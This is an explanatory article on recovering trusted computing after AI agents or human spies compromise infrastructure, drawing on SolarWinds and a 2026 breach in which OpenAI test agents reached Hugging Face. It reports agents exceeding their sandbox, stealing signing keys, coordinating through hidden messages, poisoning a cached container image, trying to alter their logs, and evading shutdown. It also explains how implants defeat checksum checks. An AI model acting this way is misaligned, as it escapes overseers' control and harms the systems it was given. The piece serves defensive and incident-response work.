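# Restoring trustworthy computing after a hostile AI has compromised infrastructure

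## What must be trusted in a computer, and what a hostile AI changes

Restoring trustworthy computing begins after the owners of a network have removed an intruder and need to know which machines they can rely on again. Security teams have done this for decades after attacks by criminals and foreign intelligence services. In July 2026 they had to do it after an attack by AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out long tasks on their own. The subject draws on cryptography, compiler design and chip manufacture because an intruder can hide in any part of a computer.

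Suppose an AI system has had administrator access to a hospital group's network for six weeks. Its operators notice, shut down the servers it was running on and cancel the passwords it used. The hospitals' four thousand computers still display appointments and receive lab results, and nothing looks wrong. The AI may have altered all of these computers or none, and the logs that could settle the question are stored on disks the AI could write to.

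Scanning everything may not reveal what the AI changed, because a scanner is a program that reads the disk through other software, and the AI could have changed both. How much a scan can be trusted therefore depends heavily on how far below the scanner the changes might go.

### From the application down to the factory

Applications are the top layer. An attacker who alters the hospital's prescribing program can read and change prescriptions, along with anything else the program has permission to open. Reinstalling the program from a clean installer removes the alteration.

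The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, runs beneath the applications and divides memory, disk and network access among them. An attacker who controls it controls every application and can also hide files. When a virus scanner requests a list of files, an altered operating system can leave out the attacker's, so the scanner misses them even though it is working as designed.

Compilers produce both applications and operating systems. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write, which people can read, into processor instructions, which people can read only with great effort. A compromised compiler can add a back door to every program it translates, leaving no trace in the source code. Programmers normally use the old version of a compiler to build the new one, so a compromised compiler can also compromise later versions.

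Firmware is software stored in a device's own chips, and it runs before or beneath the operating system. The main circuit board, disk drive and network card all have firmware. Even if the hospital's technicians wiped a disk and reinstalled Windows, the attacker's code could remain in the firmware, where it can tamper with the new copy as it loads.

The chips themselves must also be trusted. An altered circuit could weaken the random numbers used to make encryption keys, or switch off a protection when it receives a particular value. Reinstalling software does not remove the alteration, and a thorough search requires taking the chip apart under a microscope. An attacker who comes in over a network cannot rewire an ordinary chip that already exists, but it can alter the design files for future chips or break into the server where a manufacturer assembles its updates. These are supply-chain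 attacks, which tamper with a product before it reaches its user, and a single intrusion can reach all of a manufacturer's customers.

A system's *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. Here, "trusted" means that the system's security depends on a component, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. On an ordinary office computer, the base includes tens of millions of lines of code and billions of transistors, which no person has ever checked in full. An *implant* is code or circuitry that an attacker has hidden in a system to keep access or alter its behaviour.

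Defenders have some standard tools against implants, but each relies on an assumption that a deep compromise can break. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if the file changes at all. Comparing today's hash with one from before the break-in shows whether anyone has altered the file, but only if the attacker couldn't reach the old hash and the machine computing the new one is clean. A *digital signature* is a mark that a software maker adds to a file using a secret number, its *signing key*, and that anyone can check with a matching public number. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the key signed the file. An attacker who steals the key, or slips an implant into the file before the maker signs it, can therefore produce a malicious file with a valid signature. An *air gap* means keeping a computer off every network. This blocks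 the attacker's easiest way in, but someone will eventually bring in an update on a USB stick, which could carry an implant.

### What an AI intruder adds

All of this applies to human intruders too, and spies have used most of it. The high price of skilled labour has been the main protection for ordinary organisations. A deep implant took scarce specialists a long time, so a hospital could reasonably assume that nobody had targeted it with one. That assumption looks much weaker if an AI can do the specialists' work, because it can run as thousands of copies. This argument about cost remains conjecture, but other parts of the threat have already occurred in practice.

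A hostile AI can attend to many systems at once. In the breach of July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, put the number of agents at 1,200 or more. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents in separate test runs passing messages to one another and setting up lasting access for themselves. The agents also moved fast, breaking into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19.

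The evidence for self-copying so far comes from laboratories. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can break into a machine and install a working copy, which can then do the same to the next machine, so defenders must disable every copy. The researchers had told the models to do this and had given them easy targets, so the result is evidence that models can copy themselves, but not that they are inclined to. The best guide to inclination is *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It separates documented behaviours from those that people only fear. The documented behaviours include models copying themselves to outside servers and getting around shutdown mechanisms.

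Evidence from July 2026 suggests that AI agents have prepared for their own removal only in part. The agents did create lasting access, and after OpenAI had cleaned up an earlier compromise on July 5 and 6, agents got out by another route from July 8. But OpenAI attributes their actions to the effort to solve the test problems, and does not describe a plan to survive a clean-up. The motive matters less to whoever cleans up than one might hope, because an unauthorised account left behind for an innocent reason can still be used to get in.

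An AI might deliberately leave dormant copies of itself behind, though this is only conjecture. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) imagines an AI that splits its files among many household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that the emergency is over, the program reassembles the AI. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI scattered like this might run very slowly, and that it would first need credentials for all those devices. The scenario is still worth considering because such an attacker's best opportunity would come just after the defenders relax.

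The AI in the hospital case may also still be running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful system runs across many computers and there is no single plug to pull. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### Containment, threat neutralization, recovery

Gruetzemacher's paper is one of the few about what to do after humans lose control of an AI. It divides the response into three stages, in a fixed order. The first is *containment*, in which defenders cut the AI off from what it needs to operate, which at the largest scale means data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. The AI may survive containment, as long as it can no longer act freely. *Threat neutralization* then removes the AI or its ability to come back. Finally, *recovery* repairs the damage from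 both the AI and the containment.

The order matters because if the defenders skip the middle step and reconnect the networks, the surviving copies become active again and everyone is back where they were before containment. Gruetzemacher is writing about catastrophes, but the same reasoning applies to the hospital group, which gains little by reconnecting four thousand machines if one of them still contains a way in.

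Neutralization, the middle step, is urgent because containment itself does harm. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into classes by severity. The mildest disrupts no more than a single data centre, while the most drastic shuts down power and other critical infrastructure and could harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. The longer neutralization takes, the more this damage accumulates and the more tempting it becomes to declare the machines clean. Under the framework, drastic measures stay in force until verification shows that the threat is gone, but Gruetzemacher largely leaves verification out of the paper's scope and offers little on how to do it.

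Vermeer, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, assessed technical options against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and found significant limitations and risks in each. Vermeer suggested building an AI to hunt down the rogue one. Gruetzemacher takes up this idea as a tool for neutralization, but warns that the new AI would probably need as much freedom as the rogue one. The defenders would then have a second powerful program on their networks and would have to ask whether they could trust it.

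The paper mainly distinguishes between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible", terms it takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A response plan is useful only in the first kind of case. The only sensible way to deal with the second is to make changes beforehand so that regaining control would be possible, even if extremely costly. Gruetzemacher's examples include making sure people can always shut down power stations by hand, whatever the software does.

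According to Gruetzemacher, replacing the network and computing infrastructure outright would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. But Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that anyone would choose this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

### Is recovery possible at all?

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread through so many systems. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control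 over resources before anyone detects it. Both concerns are more about how much the AI already controls than about how intelligent it is.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), hypothesise that limits set by physics, information theory and the difficulty of certain computations could support defences even against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI tries to read. The two add protections as the AI grows more capable, ending with the *one-time pad*. Alice writes her message as a string of bits *m*, takes an equally long key *k* of truly random bits that only she and Bob hold, and sends *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, which flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. For every possible message of that length, exactly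 one key would have produced the same *c*, and all keys are equally likely. An AI that intercepts *c* therefore learns nothing from it about the message except its length, however intelligent the AI is and however much computing power it has.

That argument is sound, but it covers only the message on its way from Alice to Bob. If Alice's computer has an implant, the AI can read the message before she encrypts it. The mathematics helps people who already have a machine they can trust, which the hospital lacks. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect good engineering to slow the attacker down and make detection more likely, but they do not promise perfect defence.

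*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that several of the proposed safeguards have already failed against humans. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap, and people can get around cryptography by persuading or tricking others. The reply is more favorable to requiring several people to approve anything dangerous, since an AI would then have to persuade all of them. It also concedes that nobody can show the whole approach to be unworkable.

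Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes their position as being that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Their chapter on open conflict is titled "We'd Lose". On this view there is no recovery to plan, because nobody would survive to carry it out. Yudkowsky has since argued that some failures allow no second attempt. In the discussion under his *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), critics answer that people can learn a great deal from earlier, survivable failures, and defenders reply that the question is whether they will learn enough. Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven and considers it an open question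 whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different opponents in mind. Rebuilding requires that the attacker has lost, or at least that it no longer controls every machine that could be used to rebuild. That condition held for the agents of July 2026, and recovery went ahead, but by definition it would not hold for a superintelligence that had already won. Nobody knows how capable an attacker between these two extremes can be before recovery becomes impossible, and the answer probably depends a good deal on what defenders have set aside in advance.

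### Clean, rebuild or replace

The hospital group has three possible strategies. It can *clean* its existing machines by looking for implants and removing the ones it finds. This is the cheapest and quickest strategy, but it leaves any undetected implants in place.

Technicians can *rebuild* by discarding all the existing software and starting from a program short enough for people to read in full. They use it to build a slightly larger program, and so on up to a working system. They don't have to find the software implants, because they keep none of the old software. But the new software still runs on the old chips and firmware, and the work is slow.

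Or the hospital can *replace* the machines, which also removes the old firmware and chips. Gruetzemacher's "nearly complete confidence" here depends on the manufacturer being uncompromised, because factories run on computers too. If the AI reached the manufacturer's design files or update server, the hospital may buy four thousand new machines that contain the same implant. Older machines kept in storage since before the attack may then be safer than new ones.

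## How SolarWinds and the 2026 OpenAI agent breach were cleaned up

Real recoveries usually combine cleaning with rebuilding, and two have left a detailed public record. In December 2020, US government agencies and companies learned that spies had got into their networks through an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to clean up after a breach by OpenAI's agents.

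### An update with a valid signature

Orion monitors an organisation's servers and network equipment and stores passwords for many of them, which makes it a good target for spies. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published in May 2021, the intruders had been in the company's systems for at least nine months before they tampered with Orion. In October 2019 they added harmless test code to see whether anyone would notice. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that SolarWinds sent this code to its customers in an ordinary update. The intruders then put a back door into versions released between March and June 2020.

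The intruders put an implant on the server that compiled SolarWinds' source code into a finished product. They did not alter the stored source code, though the company believes they copied some of it. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes how the implant waited until the server began compiling Orion, swapped one source file for a version containing the back door, and restored the original when the compiler had finished. Before the swap, the implant checked that the file was the version it expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led programmers to look for the cause.

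Programmers who read the source code before or after the build would therefore have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished program with its own key, so customers who checked the signature correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the spies hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the back door couldn't contact its operators. For the rest, the company relied on a sample of internet address lookup records, which indicated that few of the affected servers had exchanged messages with the spies. Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021) gives the US government's similar count of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies targeted.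 Thousands of organisations nevertheless had to work out whether anyone had used the back door on their network.

### What CISA told the victims to do

On December 13, 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting the US government's civilian networks, issued *Emergency Directive 21-01*. It ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off immediately, the only known remedy at the time. Agencies with the necessary skills had to copy the servers' memory first, because switching a computer off destroys evidence held there. They then had to remove the attacker's accounts and every implant they could find, and assume they had missed some. They therefore had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild it from trusted sources, and reset every password that Orion had used or stored.

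That rule was demanding, since Orion may monitor most of a network. On January 6, 2021, CISA replaced it with one that depended on what each agency's investigators found. If they could show that the back door had only signalled its presence to the spies, the agency could rebuild Orion and resume using it after reporting to CISA. If they found signs of further activity, the agency had to keep the affected servers disconnected and wait for CISA's advice before rebuilding them. In both cases, the agency had to label and isolate its backups of the affected versions so that nobody would restore the back door by accident.

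The new rule spared many agencies much rebuilding. It also made them rely on their investigators to find the traces of spies who were very good at hiding them.

For the worst-affected networks, CISA published a separate procedure, CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*. Its main steps, which agencies had to carry out in order, were:

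1. Disconnect the whole network from the internet.
2. Reset, twice, the account that protects the network's login tickets.
3. Remove the known implants, compare the firmware of network devices with hashes from the manufacturer, and reload clean firmware where possible.
4. Rebuild the machines that the attacker altered.
5. Replace passwords and other secrets throughout the network, including those for network devices.
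6. Cut the link between the office network and its cloud services, and clean up the cloud accounts.
7. Restart every server and workstation, and check that each step is complete on all of them.

The double reset guards against forged login tickets, which let an attacker return without an implant. When a user logs in to a typical Windows network, a central server issues a ticket that other machines accept as proof of identity. The server protects these tickets with a key derived from the password of one special account. An attacker who has copied that key can forge a ticket for anyone, including an administrator. Windows stores the account's previous password and can still accept tickets made with it, so a single reset may leave the stolen key working.

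Vumetric's *CISA* (2021), a news summary of the guidance, put the disruption at three to five days without internet access. No test at the end proves the network is clean. Senior leaders receive a list of what the technicians did and an estimate of the remaining risk, then decide whether they are confident enough to reconnect.

The repaired version of Orion still carried some risk. The National Security Agency examined it and confirmed that the malicious code was gone, but CISA warned that the spies had had long access to Orion's code and might know of weaknesses that nobody else had found. Removing the back door would not have fixed programming mistakes of that kind.

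### Building the same program more than once

SolarWinds had to prevent anyone from tampering with a build in the same way again. By May 2021 it was building its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and comparing the results. In June 2022 it announced a more thorough redesign. Its paper *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes a system that creates a fresh environment for each task and destroys it afterwards, so that an intruder cannot remain there. One environment builds the product, a second validates the build, and a third scans the product for security problems. The second has no internet connection, and only a few staff are authorised to use it. The system also signs a record of every step, and the company checks these records before each release.

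Comparing builds only works if the same source code always produces exactly the same program, which ordinary compilers don't guarantee. A timestamp in the file is enough to make two untampered builds differ. SolarWinds therefore changed how it compiles all its products so that the output is predictable (a later section explains these reproducible builds). If one build server now has an implant like the one from 2020, its output will differ from the other server's and the company will know something is wrong.

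If builds from several environments are compared, an attacker would have to make the same change in every environment to escape notice, which is much harder than altering one. The comparison would not reveal a change to the source code itself, or to a compiler that all the environments use, because every build would contain the same back door.

### Why the courts went back to paper

The US federal courts took a simpler approach and kept highly sensitive documents off their electronic filing system. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021) announced on January 6 that courts would accept these documents only on paper or on a device such as a USB stick, and would store them on a stand-alone computer. The courts had suspended their use of Orion. A security audit was examining weaknesses in the filing system that put sealed documents at great risk, and investigators were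 looking into an apparent break-in.

Two days later the federal court in Washington began taking such documents on paper at the clerk's office (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Highly Sensitive Documents May Not Be Filed on CM/ECF*, 2021). The courts could move this fast because they didn't have to find out whether the filing system was clean. They accepted that paper would be a burden and limited it to the most sensitive documents, so most sealed filings stayed in the electronic system.

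### OpenAI's first clean-up

The agents in the 2026 breach first compromised a package server, an internal store from which OpenAI's test machines fetched software. The server was supposed to be the machines' only route to the internet. On June 26, agents got around its controls, gained administrator rights and created accounts for themselves. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.

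On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline the same day, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on July 6. It no longer gave test machines the shared password that the agents had used as their starting point, and OpenAI had blocked the route by which the agents had gained administrator rights. Testing resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents used the rebuilt server to reach the internet.

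OpenAI had rebuilt the machine and fixed the flaw, as a competent team would after an ordinary break-in. But the new server ran the same product as the old one, and the agents found another flaw in it. A clean copy of a program has all the weaknesses of the compromised copy except those the defenders have fixed.

The rebuild also left the source of the problem in place. Agents had been using the old server to leave messages for one another, and by July 8 they had found a new way to do so on the rebuilt one. OpenAI notes that these agents ran on a model it had trained while the old message board existed, and it later concluded that this training had probably made the idea more obvious to them. Wiping the server did not change what the model had learned. In terms of Gruetzemacher's three stages, OpenAI had gone from containment to recovery without neutralizing the threat, and the people in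 charge of incident response didn't yet realise how important the agents' messages were.

### The key left in storage

Agents regained access more easily the next time. On July 13, agents stole the package server's signing key, which the server used to mark its access tokens as genuine, and OpenAI did not notice. On July 19, agents running on a different model in a separate test came across signing-key material in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with what was needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The new agents forged an administrator token, and the server accepted it.

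The agents needed no implant, as OpenAI points out, because the signing key let them make new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. A malware scan could have found the server clean while anyone with the key could still get in. Deleting the agents' accounts would not have kept them out, and neither would wiping the server if the technicians had then restored the old key. The remedy is to replace the key, so that the server rejects everything signed with the old one. Deleting the leftover files would not have been enough, because OpenAI found that an earlier test run had also sent a signing key to an outside website.

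This can work without anyone having planned it, and defenders looking for a hidden plan could easily miss a file that one intruder left and another picked up.

The agents used their administrator access to break into other parts of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the records that investigators use to work out what happened, so those credentials need replacing early in a clean-up.

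### OpenAI's second clean-up

This time OpenAI dealt with the connected systems and the models as well as the server:

- **July 19:** The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.
- **July 20:** Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and started a full rebuild of the cluster (the group of connected machines), its database and its storage. They also cut the test machines off from outside networks and later removed the package server from the test environment altogether.
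- **July 23:** OpenAI had shut down all known work with the family of models involved and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- **July 25:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- **July 29:** OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from the same family, a copy of a model saved during training, which it had missed because it was little used.

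OpenAI found the extra checkpoint six days after it had locked the weights away. The company was searching its own computers for its own models, and nothing suggests that anyone had hidden this one. Finding every copy of an AI that had deliberately spread to other people's machines would be much harder. A later section discusses whether people can trust a suspect model again.

An agent also made a change that could have undone a rebuild. Starting on July 9, it replaced a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in the package server's cache of recently fetched files. Machines fetch images by name, and the agent's version had the name of a trusted image, so a machine that requested the trusted one could have received and run the agent's code. This was a small supply-chain attack inside a single company. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had fetched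 or run the image.

If technicians had rebuilt the affected test machines from that cache, though, they might have installed the agent's code themselves. CISA ordered agencies to isolate their old Orion backups because of the same danger. Anyone rebuilding from stored software first needs some reason to believe that the store is clean.

### Hugging Face rebuilds what it cannot judge

Hugging Face found and contained the break-in before it knew who was responsible. It cut the agents off on July 13, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, the company had closed the weaknesses that let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected. It had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution.

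On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials that it had found among the agents' files. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

To reconstruct what the agents had done, Hugging Face ran AI models over a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before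 they need it. This kind of analysis depends on accurate logs. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records, but that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors relied on.

The investigators still couldn't always tell whether they had found a rootkit, an implant that hides an intruder from the operating system. The agents had scattered pieces of hacking exercises across Hugging Face's systems, and these closely resembled rootkits. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of a news report from The Register, the company rebuilt a system whenever there was doubt. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images.

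This seems like the right policy for anyone who can manage it, because a team that rebuilds doesn't have to settle every argument about a suspicious file. Hugging Face could manage it partly because of how it ran its servers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the recovery to mass replacement of credentials, AI-assisted analysis and "immutable infrastructure", which means that technicians never repair a running server but replace it with a new one made from a stored image. Rebuilding would be much harder for the hospital group from the previous section, whose staff have set up and patched its four thousand computers over many years.

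Hugging Face also reported that it had checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean. The check was important because customers download both. OpenAI later reported that on July 13 agents had changed a private source-code repository at Hugging Face and proposed an addition to the code. The proposal never became part of a release, but the agents had come within a few steps of the kind of attack that hit SolarWinds' customers.

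### Neither attack is known to have reached firmware or hardware

SolarWinds' customers and the two AI companies could recover by replacing software and credentials because, as far as anyone knows, the attackers had not altered firmware or chips. CISA asked agencies to compare the firmware of their network devices with the manufacturers' hashes. But the rebuilt servers kept their old firmware and chips, so the recoveries depended on those not having been tampered with.

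The SolarWinds case is the better evidence about a patient intruder. The spies were in the company's systems for most of two years before the attack became public, and even after a long investigation SolarWinds could not determine exactly when or how they first got in. It narrowed the possibilities to three likely ones and said it believed the intruders were gone. However, the spies wanted information, and they used the back door on only a small fraction of the networks it had reached.

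OpenAI's agents were faster and much less careful. They were looking for answers to a hacking test with 898 problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents often left behind the keys to files they had encrypted, which helped investigators, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. An AI that wanted to survive a clean-up would have had good reason to be more careful, leave no keys behind and deceive reviewers.

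Outside checks on the recovery are also incomplete. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the review covered only July 7 to 13. The review therefore leaves out the agents' return on July 19 and the rebuilding that followed. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but it was working on OpenAI's side.

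## Why finding implants does not prove a system clean

When Hugging Face's investigators couldn't tell whether they had found a real rootkit or a harmless fragment, the company rebuilt the system. It had good reason not to keep looking, because a search that finds nothing proves very little. A machine with a well-hidden implant would also produce an empty report. Repeated empty searches make an implant less likely, but how much less depends on how often the search misses previously unseen kinds of implant, which is hard to measure.

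Better tools would help, but there is a limit that no tool can pass.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is a virus. A virus here is a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. The argument goes as follows:

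1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D finishes its work and answers "virus" if the program infects others and "harmless" if it doesn't.
2. An attacker writes a program, C, that contains a copy of D and starts by running D on C itself.
3. If D answers "virus", C does nothing further. If D answers "harmless", C infects another program.
4. So if D answers "virus", C infects nothing and D is wrong. If D answers "harmless", C infects something and D is wrong again.
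5. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

Watching what programs do, instead of reading them, doesn't avoid the problem. Cohen points out that a compiler compiling a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, and that it does harm only on particular inputs. A monitor would have to recognise those inputs, which is the same problem as recognising a virus by reading its code. A similar argument shows that no program can always decide whether two differently written programs do the same thing. Defenders who find that a file differs from the original therefore have no general way to check that the difference is harmless.

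Cohen's result concerns viruses, but Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, covers implants of every sort. Under this theorem, if a question about what programs compute has different answers for different programs, no program can answer it correctly for all of them. For back doors, we can take any program A and write a new program that runs A and, if A ever finishes, opens a back door. A perfect back-door detector could then determine whether A ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every A.

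These theorems are about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so checking them all is possible in principle but not in practice, because even a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

### What the theorem leaves open

Cohen's proof shows that every detector gets some program wrong, but not that detectors fail on most programs or on the ones a hospital uses. Cohen notes that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, although some virus can evade any given detector. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) also describes a second result, that undetectable viruses exist. A detector could catch these only if it sometimes made mistakes.

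People can also prove that one particular program does what it should and nothing else, as a later section on machine-checked proofs explains. And Cohen's contradiction disappears if the detector may answer "can't tell". A defender who runs only the programs that such a detector approves will never run a virus, provided the approvals are correct, but must also turn away many harmless programs. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) avoids the contradiction in a related way, by replacing virus detection with a form of risk assessment that a program can carry out for a large class of program behaviours.

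This matters for recovery because defenders can choose what they allow back onto their machines. Cohen's example is to delete every file written after a given date, which removes any virus that started later without anyone having to recognise it. This works only with a reliable starting date, and SolarWinds never established exactly when its intruders first got in.

### Checking a machine from the inside

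The theorems assume that the detector can read the program it is checking. A scanner on a compromised machine may not be able to, since an altered operating system can hide files from it. Moving the disk to a clean computer avoids the altered operating system, but the disk's own controller still supplies the data, and an attacker may have changed the controller's firmware.

A compromised machine can pass a checksum test, in which it computes a short number from everything in its memory and a verifier compares the result with the correct value. The verifier must send a fresh random number to mix into the calculation, or the machine could replay an old result. Even then, an implant can keep a copy of the original code elsewhere in memory and read from the copy whenever the calculation reaches a part it has altered. If there is no room for a copy, the implant can compress the legitimate code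 and occupy the space this frees.

Some researchers tried to catch such tricks by timing the answer, because redirecting memory reads takes extra time. But ordinary computers vary a little in speed, so the verifier has to allow some slack, and attackers have used it to hide.

### Ten thousand machines and a 90% scan

Suppose 1,000 of an organisation's 10,000 machines carry an implant, and a scan detects 90% of the implants with no false alarms. The scan flags 900 machines and passes the other 9,100, of which 100 carry an implant.

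Passing the scan lowers the chance that a given machine is compromised from 10% to about 1.1%. But if the scan finds or misses each implant independently, the chance that it found all 1,000 in the fleet is 0.9^1000, or about 1 in 10^46. To have even a 50% chance of finding them all, it would need a 99.93% chance of catching each one.

Repeated scanning would be the obvious answer if the scans failed independently. A second scan would then leave about 10 implants, a third about 1, and after a fourth, the fleet would have a roughly 90% chance of being clean.

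Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 implants are of a kind that none of the scans can detect, perhaps because they sit in firmware that no scanner reads. The first scan still finds 900, so nobody notices a difference. The second leaves about 53 implants and the third about 50. Later scans find nothing, just as they would on a clean fleet, but the 50 implants remain. An attacker who obtains the defenders' scanner can create this situation on purpose by testing implants against it and using only those it misses.

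### How well AI models find planted back doors

AI models can read compiled programs far faster than people can, so they are the best hope for raising the hit rate. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could find back doors this way. They added back doors to open-source server programs, compiled the programs, and gave them to the agents without the source code. In most tasks, an agent had to report the exact address of the function that contained the back door. The researchers hadn't tried hard to hide the back doors and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

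The best model in the February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. In 28% of runs on clean programs, models reported problems that didn't exist. In one failure, the researchers had added seven lines to a network program so that it would execute any command arriving in a certain kind of packet. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the instruction that ran the command, but decided that it was probably a normal feature and moved on without checking where the command came from.

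False-alarm rates vary a lot between models. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which ranks models on the same benchmark, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% of backdoors but flagged 17% of clean programs, while GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest effort setting found 46% and flagged no clean programs. If Gemini's rates applied to whole machines in the fleet above, a scan would miss 510 implants and send technicians to 1,530 clean machines. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% because a real machine holds thousands of programs.

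Those scores come from models released by early 2026, and newer ones are much better at working out what compiled code does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training. The programs were compiled into 262 versions, many with added protections against analysis. Each version came with six tasks, such as decoding a private file format or undoing the effects of malware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all six on 82.3% of the versions for which it gave a gradable answer. It gave no gradable answer on 81 of the 262, largely because its safety filters blocked the work, much as commercial models had refused to read Hugging Face's logs.

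With the filters and spending limits removed, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the versions on a single try and 99.2% at least once in four tries. The test wasn't a search for back doors, because the task specified what the model had to work out and a grader with the answers picked the successful attempt. A hospital has no such grader, and Spence and colleagues consider choosing the right answer among several an open problem.

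The same figures give some evidence that repeated tries share blind spots. If each try failed independently 12% of the time, all four would fail on 0.02% of the 262 versions, or effectively none. Instead, all four tries failed on about two. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1% on one try and 98.1% within four, so it failed four times on about five versions, compared with about 0.3 if the failures were independent. The counts are small, but they suggest that running the same model again helps less than the simple calculation implies.

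Requiring two different tests to flag a program before reporting a back door can cut false alarms sharply, but it misses back doors that set off only one test. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that reports a back door only when a program's behaviour is both unusual and new. On 482 legitimate code changes to 13 programs, flagging all unusual behaviour gave average false-alarm rates of 14% for ordinary changes and 20% for new releases. Flagging all new behaviour gave rates of 10% and 58%. Requiring both brought the rates down to 0.2% and 4.3%.

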